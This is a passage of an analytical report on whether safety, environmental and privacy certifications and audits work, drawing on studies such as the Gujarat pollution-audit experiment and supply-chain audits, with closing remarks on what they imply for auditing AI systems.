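The results also call for caution because some managers may have claimed a certificate they did not have, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues checked the managers' answers against other records where they could. The survey included unusually many large firms, but even if every certified firm in it had at least 50 employees, scaling the sample up to the whole country would imply roughly 34,000 certified firms in Spain. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, put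 the number of certificates worldwide at only 56,251 in 2009, around the time of the survey.

### Two null results

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury…* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in Iran from 1999 to 2009 and found no overall effect of certification. At one certified company, the annual injury rate fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, while the rates at the other two hardly changed. The first company's improvement may not be due to certification, because its rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it received the certificate. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that departments did not report every injury to the safety office, and that this may have been deliberate after certification. Six companies are also too few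 to detect a moderate effect.

*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 pairs of South Korean factories, one certified and one not. The factories in each pair were matched on size, whether they had a safety department and whether they held an older Korean certificate. Safety representatives at the certified factories rated their management higher on leadership, worker participation and the place of safety in daily business. Injuries and deaths did not differ significantly, and Joo and Baek suggest that companies may use the standard more as a symbol than as a tool.

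However, their data do not rule out a sizeable benefit. The certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries and the others 0.33. This 27% difference is larger than the American estimate, but the sample was too small and injuries too rare to distinguish it from chance. The survey was also conducted only once, in 2021, three years after ISO published the standard.

### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

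Several Canadian provinces run their own voluntary scheme, the Certificate of Recognition. In Alberta, a certified auditor evaluates the employer's safety management system, the certificate lasts three years, and the employer audits itself in the two years between external audits. A certified employer can get up to 20% off its workers' compensation premiums if it brings its claim costs below a target, and major construction and oil and gas companies accept bids only from certified contractors. In 2016, 47% of Alberta's workforce worked for certified employers.

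*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 similar uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. It used the same difference-in-differences method as the American study, but matched firms on industry, size, premium rate and year. Certification was associated with a 14% greater reduction in lost-time injuries, which keep a worker away beyond the day of the accident. The difference was only 3% when the study also counted injuries after which the worker stayed on with modified duties.

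The gap between 14% and 3% matters for judging what the certificate achieved, because an employer can lower its lost-time rate either by preventing accidents or by giving an injured worker a desk job the next morning. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same data, concludes that part of the fall came from more of these reassignments. Reassignment may be good for the worker, who often keeps full pay and contact with colleagues, but it does not make the workplace less dangerous. The premium discount still rewards it, because shorter absences mean cheaper claims.

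Ontario's figures show a similar pattern. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…*, matched 346 certified firms with 310 others from 2009 to 2020. Lost-time injuries fell 28% more in the certified firms, while injuries without lost time fell no more than in the others. But "high-impact" injuries also fell 20% more, which is harder to explain only by firms moving injured workers to desk jobs.

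The benefit in Ontario was concentrated in construction, larger firms and recently certified firms. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and they warn that hidden differences between firms may explain even the construction result. In Alberta, McLeod and colleagues think the audit identifies firms with a lower risk of injury, but they cannot rule out that these firms already had better safety practices that would have reduced injuries anyway.

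### Procedures and prevention

Injury counts cannot show whether a firm changed its daily practices or only its paperwork. Madsen and colleagues tried to measure this directly in 2018. They sent a questionnaire to an employer representative and an employee representative at Danish workplaces, and analysed 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified workplaces that had a safety committee. The questions covered procedures, such as management's priorities and risk assessments, and prevention on the shop floor, including safety instructions and measures against accidents, physical strain, chemicals and bullying.

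On a scale from 0 to 100, certified workplaces averaged 72 for procedures and 64 for prevention, compared with 63 and 56 for uncertified workplaces. The widest gap was in how far safety was part of ordinary management, where certified workplaces scored 87 and uncertified ones 60. The two groups scored almost the same on risk assessments, which the law requires of everyone.

Madsen and colleagues then called a workplace weak on either scale if its score would have placed it in the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

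| Procedures and prevention | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Strong procedures, weak prevention | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Weak procedures, strong prevention | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Both weak | 6.5% | 24.7% |

The second row resembles decoupling, where a certificate or policy has little practice behind it. Madsen and colleagues treat the 14.8% as a sign of window dressing in a small group of certified companies. But the pattern was just as common among companies without a certificate. Among workplaces with strong procedures, prevention was weak in 18% of the certified ones and 25% of the others, so good paperwork was a somewhat better guide to practice in certified workplaces, where an auditor had seen it.

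The 6.5% that were weak on both scales are more awkward for the certification bodies. These workplaces all had active certificates, even though auditors are supposed to make such companies improve or take the certificate away.

The certificate was a reasonably good signal of strong prevention. The odds that a certified workplace had strong prevention were about 3.7 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for an uncertified one. However, the workplaces reported on themselves, and certified companies have practice describing their safety work in the terms a questionnaire uses. The survey also cannot show whether certification raised the scores or attracted workplaces that already had high ones.

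An earlier Danish case study, *Making work environment auditable* (Hohnen and Hasle, 2011), found that certified systems had trouble with complex problems of the modern workplace even when the company complied with the standard, and that certification changed which topics the company dealt with. Stress and conflict are the usual examples, because an auditor can check them less easily than a machine guard. In the survey by Madsen and colleagues, certified workplaces scored 62 on preventing psychological and social problems, compared with 58 for uncertified ones, and they also did more against bullying and threats. These results do not support the strongest version of that criticism, though the gap in prevention scores was smaller than for ordinary accidents, where certified workplaces scored 81 and uncertified ones 72.

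### Quality and environmental certificates

A certificate may affect safety even if it doesn't cover safety. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, asks a company to set out and control its main processes. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 matched companies in California and found a slight decline in injury rates among those that adopted ISO 9001. The suggested reason is that managers who write down how a job is done may notice a dangerous step and remove it. An auditor looking for quality problems would have had no particular duty to find such a step.

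ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has the same selection problem as the safety certificates, with pollution instead of accidents. According to Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, Delmas and Montiel (2008) studied 3,152 car-industry suppliers in the United States, Canada and Mexico and found that those required to report toxic releases to the American government were more likely to certify. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied 3,658 European organisations registered under EMAS, the European Union's environmental management scheme, and found that adoption was six times as intense in sectors with a worse environmental record.

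Heavier polluters are more likely to seek environmental certificates, so comparing the emissions of certified and uncertified companies without accounting for this would make the certificates appear to cause pollution. These adoption figures show which companies seek the certificate, but they cannot show whether a factory emits less after receiving it.

Researchers studying ISO 14001 have also shifted their attention from whether a company is certified to how it implements the standard. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite several studies, including Aravind and Christmann (2011), which emphasise that the benefit depends largely on implementation, especially on whether managers and employees take part. One certified factory may use its environmental procedures to make decisions, while another consults them only before an audit. A study that groups the two together will average their results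 and hide this difference.

### Why the studies disagree

*Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a literature review, cites twelve works for the view that safety management standards improve results and ten for the view that they make no difference. This count is not very informative because the works measure different things. Lo and colleagues found better safety at 211 American manufacturers after they adopted OHSAS 18001, but according to Madsen and colleagues, the study measured safety by the number of violations. A company that uses a management system to track its legal duties could quickly reduce violations without making its machines any safer. The manufacturers also had higher sales growth, labour productivity and profitability, so some of them may simply have been doing well.

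The effect also varies by sector, but not consistently. McLeod and colleagues suggest that a safety system works better in a factory, where conditions stay much the same, than on a building site that changes every week. Alberta's results fit this, since lost-time injuries fell most in manufacturing. In Ontario, however, the Certificate of Recognition helped only in construction. For a newer Ontario programme, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) reports 19% fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing, excluding COVID-19 claims, but no apparent reduction in construction.

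One possible explanation is that a scheme works best in the industry that designed it, though the evidence is mixed. The association that registers firms for Ontario's certificate specialises in infrastructure. In Alberta, where several industry associations run their own audits, the manufacturers' audit was associated with a 31% fall in lost-time injuries in manufacturing, the largest fall for any audit. The construction association's audit was associated with an 11% fall in construction, where a general-purpose audit had no effect. These results would support using assessors who know the field, but the construction association's audit was associated with a larger fall, 23%, in manufacturing, and the energy association's audit had no effect in any sector. The uncertified energy companies may have held other safety certificates, which would hide a benefit. Nobody has separated the effect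 of the assessors' knowledge from the effects of other differences between these audits.

A company's motive for seeking safety certification explains less than it first appears to, because a company can apply for commercial reasons and still improve if the audit is hard enough to require it. Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors have asked suppliers for certification, and a supplier that certifies only to keep a customer might be expected to do the minimum. But Alberta's firms also had commercial reasons to certify, namely discounts and contracts, and their lost-time injury rate fell further after certification than that of similar firms. Before certification, their rate was no lower than that of similar firms (the ratio was 1.02), so the scheme did not attract only the most safety-minded.

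Whether an audit is hard enough varies within a single scheme. Alberta offers a separate version of the certificate for firms with up to ten employees. Almost half of the audits for this version gave a score of 100%, the scores were unrelated to injuries, and the certificate had little or no effect. The easier audit may be part of the problem, along with small firms' more limited money and expertise. In Saskatchewan, according to the Partnership for Work, Health and Safety's *Certificate of Recognition (COR) audit program*, the benefit came mainly from firms with fewer than 20 employees that had taken the standard audit instead of the small-firm version.

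In the standard audits, scores were related to injury rates. Alberta firms with lower scores had more injuries. British Columbia's construction firms need 80% to pass, and all that pass receive the same certificate. *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (Institute for Work & Health, 2019) reports that firms at the minimum had clearly different injury rates from those above 95%. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially those on assessing and controlling hazards and on investigating accidents. On some other parts, nearly every firm scored high, so those scores could not be used to distinguish safe firms from dangerous ones.

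## How auditors' training and pay change what they report

An auditor may pass a dangerous firm without noticing the danger, or may notice it and leave it out of the report. Training helps auditors notice more, but it does little when an auditor expects to lose the client by reporting a problem. That auditor might report the problem if someone other than the client chose and paid them. Studies of pollution audits in India and of factory audits in 66 countries help separate the effects of competence and independence.

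### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each of these plants, except the most polluting, hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gas, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

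These auditors had the right qualifications. Each four-person team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

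Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010. The rest continued as before.

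The researchers assigned an auditor to each reformed plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. To test whether the auditors' reports were true, engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks. They independently repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spot, typically about ten days later.

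In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

### False reports of compliance

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineering colleges also checked a sample of the plants that had kept the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, and that 73% of the plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

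The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all eight air and water pollutants in the analysis.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29% | 5% |

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this by about 80% but did not end false reporting. Auditors of reformed plants still reported 39% of soot readings as just under the limit, a suspiciously high share compared with 14% in the back-checks.

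Some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' could have arisen without false reporting. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, which would make a low reading accurate but unrepresentative. However, plants under the reformed audits also knew the date, and most of the gap disappeared there, so staging probably does not explain most of it. Staging also does not explain why auditors reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure properly.

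The reform made an auditor's pass much stronger evidence of compliance. Suppose auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit. Under the old arrangement, they would also have passed about 65% of the readings over the limit, so a pass multiplied the odds of real compliance by only about 1.5. In the reformed audits, they would have passed about 14% of those readings, so a pass multiplied the odds by about 7. The chance that a reading reported as compliant really was compliant rose from 66% to 92%.

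### The same firms under two sets of rules

Duflo and colleagues compared how the same audit firm reported at reformed and ordinary plants, because more honest firms might have volunteered for the reformed audits and made the reform look better than it was. They could make this comparison for the firms that worked under both arrangements at once, which were 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points.

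Each firm had the same certification in both cases, so its qualifications cannot explain the difference. A firm could employ several teams, so it may have sent its more careful people to the reformed plants. That would still mean the firm had competent staff all along and used them when accuracy was in its financial interest.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all four. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor might accept higher pay without auditing any better if nobody checked the work. Back-checks would do little while a reputation for leniency still brought in clients, and random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the laboratory.

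The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), after falling throughout 2009. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants outside the reform if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

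### From truthful reports to less pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. One water measure was biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much oxygen the waste will take from a river. For plants whose waste water received no further treatment, 0.21 standard deviations on this measure is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average back-check reading was 191.

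A plant could therefore cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Water pollution fell clearly, while the change in air pollution was small and uncertain. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

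The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant emitted over ten times the limit. Truthful reports to the regulator therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up. A truthful audit that goes only to the client would lack this effect.

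Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, although they had to make strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They warned that the improvement might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the design. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the state's audit scheme of January 2015 provides for random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. India's national rules of August 2025 combine certified auditors with provisions for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. At the end of December 2025, the environment ministry (MoEFCC) was still choosing an agency to run the national scheme.

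### What training adds to a factory audit

The Gujarat experiment changed the auditors' incentives but not their training. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses data on both. It covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories, carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms. Most of the factories were in China, and many made clothes. The auditors checked whether each factory followed a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

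Short and colleagues used observational data, but they compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not distort the result. They also adjusted for audit team size, whether the factory had advance notice and whether the visit was a follow-up. The auditing firm said it assigned auditors by language and availability and made sure each team had a qualified leader, so it is less likely to have systematically sent its best-trained auditors to the worst factories.

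| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported | Expected number, from an average of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One more auditing-skills course | 2% more | 6.6 |
| Seven more auditing-skills courses | About 15% more | 7.5 |
| A team member with a graduate degree | No detectable difference | 6.5 |
| Whole team trained in a certification protocol | No detectable difference | 6.5 |
| A team member who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer | 6.2 |
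| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer | 5.9 |

Short and colleagues measured a team's training by the number of courses its best-trained member had taken. The courses taught practical skills, such as interpreting national labour law and spotting a manipulated payroll. Each additional course was associated with about 0.14 more violations found, or about one more for every seven courses. The association shrank to just over 1% per course, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers looked only at teams of two or more or left out each factory's first audit.

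General education made no detectable difference to the number of violations auditors reported, but nearly all of them had a bachelor's degree, so the comparison only covers the effect of a further degree. The estimate is compatible with a further degree leading to between 2% fewer and 8% more reported violations. Training in a protocol such as SA8000, a standard for working conditions, also had no clear effect. This training teaches auditors which topics to cover, but that may not help much if a manager has prepared a second, false set of wage records.

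Teams with more experienced auditors reported more violations. Teams whose longest-serving member had been with the firm for two years reported about 6.1, and the figure rose to 6.7 at six years before levelling off. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that experienced auditors learn, for example, how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the audit.

The gender of the auditors may also affect what they report. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more. One possible reason is that most workers in these factories are women, who talk more openly to female auditors. Even an auditor with excellent technical knowledge could miss a problem if nobody mentions it.

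### Who pays and who returns

Audits paid for by the supplier or its agent listed 8% fewer violations, roughly 5.9 instead of 6.5. A team would need about four more auditing-skills courses to make up the difference. Unlike the effect of training, the effect of payment remained significant in all the study's checks on narrower groups of audits.

Eight per cent is much less than the distortion in Gujarat, perhaps because these factories had less power over their auditors. The buyer, usually a multinational company, nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A Gujarat plant could withhold its auditor's fee and hire a different auditor the next year. If this explanation is right, having someone other than the client pay achieves only part of the possible improvement, and who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. However, the two studies measure different things,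 and neither tested this explanation directly.

Teams with a member who had audited the factory before listed about 6.2 violations, 4% fewer than other teams. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may have grown friendly with the managers or look in the same places as last time. They recommend rotating individual auditors. Rotation is unlikely to be enough, since Gujarat had a three-year limit on audit firms and still got false reports.

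### Violations found and dangers removed

More violations in a report do not necessarily mean less risk in the factory. The study counted every violation equally, so a blocked emergency exit added as much to the total as an unmarked aisle. A team that listed three minor faults and missed a locked exit would score higher than a team that found only the exit. Nobody back-checked these audits. The better-trained teams probably found more real problems, but they may also have been quicker to write up trivial ones.

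A falling violation count is just as hard to interpret. Factories averaged 9.1 violations in their first audit and 5.0 in their fourth. Some must have fixed problems, but some may have learned what to hide, and some later visits only followed up on earlier findings.

In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) compared consecutive audits by the same firm and found that violations fell by 22% on average, from 7.2 to 5.6. When the best-trained member of the earlier audit team had taken 12.7 courses of any kind, rather than the average 6.9, violations fell by about three percentage points more, or about 0.2 violations. This extra decline appeared only when the factory had known the date of the earlier audit.

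Hugill and colleagues see advance notice of an audit as a sign of trust, which makes managers more willing to learn from a knowledgeable auditor. This is plausible, and it would mean that expertise helps auditors advise managers as well as detect problems. Management-system auditors have less room to help this way because ISO bans them from suggesting remedies.

Part of the improvement could also come from how the researchers measured it. They compared factories with the same number of recorded violations, but a well-trained team probably leaves fewer violations unrecorded. The next auditors would then find fewer violations even if the factory had changed nothing. This doesn't explain why the benefit was limited to announced audits, but the measured improvement is so small that it is weak evidence either way.

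### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate, according to *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012). Short and colleagues report that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of the victims.

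RINA (2014) replied that its auditors had found emergency exits, evacuation plans and fire-fighting measures in place, and that a certification body is "not in a position to verify day-to-day implementation". RINA (2018) later maintained that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. It would not release the audit report, citing legal reasons. The body that accredits SA8000 certifiers revised the standard after the fire, especially on fire safety.

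Another auditor had also found the factory acceptable. KiK, a clothing company that bought from the factory, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings remained. The last of those audits was in December 2011.

RINA's explanation is possible, since someone can unlock a door for an auditor and lock it again the next morning. The barred windows are harder to explain this way, unless the bars went up after the visit. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors overlooked the hazards, saw them and said nothing, or saw a factory that was briefly safe. More training might have helped if the auditors overlooked the hazards. If the factory staged its compliance, an unannounced return visit, like the back-checks in Gujarat, would have been more likely to expose it.

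If RINA is right, the certificate was accurate on the day of the audit but did not protect the workers two months later. Whether or not RINA is right, a buyer who relied on the certificate would have been wrong about the factory.

### Competence and independence

A hazard appears in the report only if the auditor notices it and then writes it down. The chance of this is *d* × *r*, where *d* is the chance that the auditor notices the hazard and *r* is the chance that an auditor who has noticed it reports it. Training mainly raises *d*, and independence mainly raises *r*.

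Suppose an auditor notices 60% of hazards and reports 35% of those, which is about the share of excessive readings that auditors disclosed under Gujarat's old arrangement. Then 21% of all hazards reach the report. Training the auditor to notice 90% of hazards would raise this to about 32%. If the auditor instead reported about 86% of the hazards they noticed, as auditors did with excessive readings in the reformed audits, 52% would reach the report with no extra training. Both changes together would raise the share to 77%.

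Expertise helps little while *r* is low, and a skilled auditor with the wrong incentives may even produce a more convincing false report. Incentives also affect how much auditors know. Gujarat's low fees discouraged auditors from taking samples at all, which reduced what they knew as well as what they disclosed.

Independence alone does not raise *d*. For the American hospital algorithm, *d* was close to zero because ordinary accuracy tests would have shown nothing wrong, and assigning auditors at random and paying them generously would not have changed that.

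The evidence for expertise mostly concerns specific investigative skills. Auditors who had taken courses on labour law and false payrolls reported more problems, but there was no detectable link with further degrees or knowledge of a certification protocol. Short and colleagues did not measure whether auditors had worked in a garment factory or understood its machinery, so their study only indirectly supports requiring domain expertise. Such expertise may matter more for AI, where the hazard can be a questionable choice of what to predict, which is harder to see than a blocked exit.

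Back-checks would also be harder in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the readings. A second tester with access to an AI system and the data could rerun the system on the same cases and compare error rates. But no instrument can show that an impact assessment overlooked an important harm. Another expert would have to redo the assessment, and the two experts might reasonably disagree.

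## Privacy impact assessments in US agencies and at Snap

Privacy law offers a few cases in which outsiders could compare a weak assessment with a better one. A privacy impact assessment examines a project's use of personal data. Organisations have used them increasingly since the mid-1990s, according to *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024). The United States made them compulsory for federal agencies in 2002, and the European Union later did the same for companies and public bodies that plan risky uses of personal data. In both systems the organisation proposing the project writes the assessment, whereas American regulators ordered Facebook to use outside firms.

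### What the law requires

The US E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to carry out a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying an information system that holds data on identifiable people. The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it online if practicable. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, a 2008 law review article by Bamberger and Mulligan, describes the more detailed guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2003. An agency must identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, choose measures to reduce the risks and give reasons for the final design. It must also state which choices it made as a result of the assessment, which amounts to self-reported evidence that the assessment had an effect.

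The European duty comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU. It applies when a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by the British privacy regulator, an assessment must describe what the organisation will do with the data and why, evaluate whether this is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to people, and list the measures that will address those risks.

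Under Article 36, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts if the assessment shows a high risk that its measures do not reduce. If the organisation rates the remaining risk as medium, it can go ahead without first showing the regulator the assessment.

In a 2019 case against South Wales Police, Britain's High Court held that an organisation preparing a privacy impact assessment has to use "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and that it fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. This test requires more than covering the required topics, but it is lenient about quality.

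For *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (2026), Hansen, Runge and colleagues ran a small survey in 2025, asking 29 practitioners who writes data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in Europe. In 45% of cases the team had only two to four members. Data protection officers, IT experts and specialists in the relevant use were each on more than four-fifths of the teams, while representatives of the people whose data were involved were on 17%. Domain expertise therefore seems fairly common on these teams. However, the researchers found respondents through professional networks and social media, which may have favoured organisations that take the work seriously.

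### The passport and the border form

Bamberger and Mulligan compared two American agencies that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. A scanner can read such a chip without touching it. In February 2005 the State Department proposed a chip for US passports that would hold the information on the data page and a digital copy of the photograph. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose a similar chip for the form that foreign visitors carry across land borders, as part of US-VISIT, its programme for recording who enters and leaves the country. This chip would hold only a number pointing to the visitor's record in a database.

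The State Department's assessment ran to seven paragraphs and less than two pages. It did not mention the radio chip, identify any privacy risk or describe any tests. In its proposed rule, the department also decided against encryption, reasoning that the chip held only what anyone could already read on the data page.

That argument overlooked how a thief would get the data. Someone has to open a printed passport to read it, but a hidden reader could take the data from a chip without the owner noticing, which is known as skimming. An attacker could use skimming to track passport holders or pick out Americans in a crowd. Department officials had discussed skimming among themselves as early as January 2003, but the department left it out of the assessment and did not order tests until February 2005, several months after the assessment was complete.

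After public criticism, the department made the passport safer by adding shielding material to the cover, a locking code that limits access to authorised readers, and encryption. The passport launched a year late. The critics probably deserve more credit for these changes than the assessment does. Bamberger and Mulligan note that the department never reconsidered whether to use a radio chip.

DHS wrote much more, and the two US-VISIT assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan examined were eight and 33 pages long. They described the system's architecture, data flows and who had access, and listed threats and countermeasures in charts. The department's chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the programme's design.

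Even this assessment came late. The E-Government Act requires agencies to carry out an assessment before they develop or buy the technology. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the act, complained that DHS had not carried out and published one for its biometric technology. DHS published the first US-VISIT assessment on 4 January 2004, as it began to use the system.

DHS gave up the radio tags in February 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessment contributed greatly to that decision by drawing attention to the project's aims, performance and risks. But Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said DHS dropped the tags because they could not do their job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out that a tag could not show whether the person leaving was the one who had entered. Trials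 at five border crossings had also revealed reliability problems. DHS might well have abandoned the tags without any privacy assessment.

### Why the assessments differed

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to the privacy staff at DHS. Congress created the post of chief privacy officer when it set up the department, and the first person to hold it, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had done similar work at the Commerce Department. She reported directly to Chertoff's predecessor, Tom Ridge, and kept both the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments.

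Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had handled privacy in business or in negotiations with the EU. Some worked in a central office and others inside the operating units, and US-VISIT had its own privacy officer. An expert could therefore raise a problem while colleagues were still designing the system. Kelly also persuaded Ridge to set up an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which met quarterly, set its own agenda and questioned officials about their projects.

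At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy along with many other things, and civil servants did the routine work. Bamberger and Mulligan describe some of these civil servants as having substantial and impressive privacy experience, but none had authority comparable to Kelly's. This matters for proposals to require expert assessors because it suggests that knowledgeable staff may achieve little if nobody has to listen to them.

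The dates weaken part of the explanation. Both US-VISIT assessments came out in 2004, and DHS did not announce the first members of the outside committee until February 2005, so the committee cannot have improved either assessment, though it may have improved later ones. DHS also did not complete its feasibility study of the radio tags until January 2005, and its *Authentication of ePassports Privacy Impact Assessment* (2006) lists a separate assessment of the exit system from July 2005. The two long assessments are therefore better evidence of how US-VISIT treated privacy in general than of how DHS judged radio chips.

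The departments also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. DHS was new, so Kelly could help shape its routines instead of having to change old ones, and Ridge supported the work. Congress had criticized US-VISIT before it started. The legal duty also differed slightly. The budget office let agencies decide whether to assess systems that hold data on foreigners, so DHS did by choice what the State Department had to do for American citizens. This makes the effort at DHS more impressive, but it also points to a selection effect. A department that cared enough to appoint and protect a strong privacy officer might have written better assessments than the State Department even under a weaker one.

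Kelly's departure provides a partial test of how much the DHS assessments depended on one person. The post stayed empty for ten months, Chertoff moved authority away from the privacy office, and the next officer had little experience of privacy policy. If the assessments had depended entirely on Kelly, they should have become noticeably thinner. Yet CDT (2008), an American digital rights group, told the Senate that assessments at DHS and some other agencies were 25 to 35 pages long, while most of those at the State Department were one or two. This suggests that the contrast extended beyond two projects and that the routines at DHS outlasted the person who started them. However, length is a poor measure of quality, and nobody seems to have checked whether the later documents found the real risks.

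### Counting the missing assessments

Official figures for 2006 gave a very different picture of the two departments. Agencies reported that 16% of the systems covered by the law had no complete or current assessment. At DHS the share was 76%, the highest of the agencies Bamberger and Mulligan list, followed by the Defense Department at 63% and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at 52%. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its covered systems, an impossible figure that apparently arose because agencies used the terms differently. Half of the assessments listed on the State Department's website were not available there.

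By coverage alone, the State Department ranked far above DHS. The figures are consistent with the case study, since a department can write a few thorough assessments and neglect the rest, but they limit what Kelly's office can be said to have achieved. GAO reported in 2007 that DHS had developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing the privacy risks. In 2005, GAO had found that three other agencies' assessments of data mining did not adequately address the legal requirements, and that the FBI had not written one.

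Environmental law suggests another remedy. Congress modelled the requirement for privacy impact assessments roughly on the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies have had to write since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Many agencies resisted at first. Compliance improved after a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidance and courts began to stop projects with inadequate statements. But by 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court, and the Bush administration had left the budget office without a senior privacy official. An expert with Kelly's standing may matter most when nobody outside the agency enforces the rules.

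### Snap's five assessments

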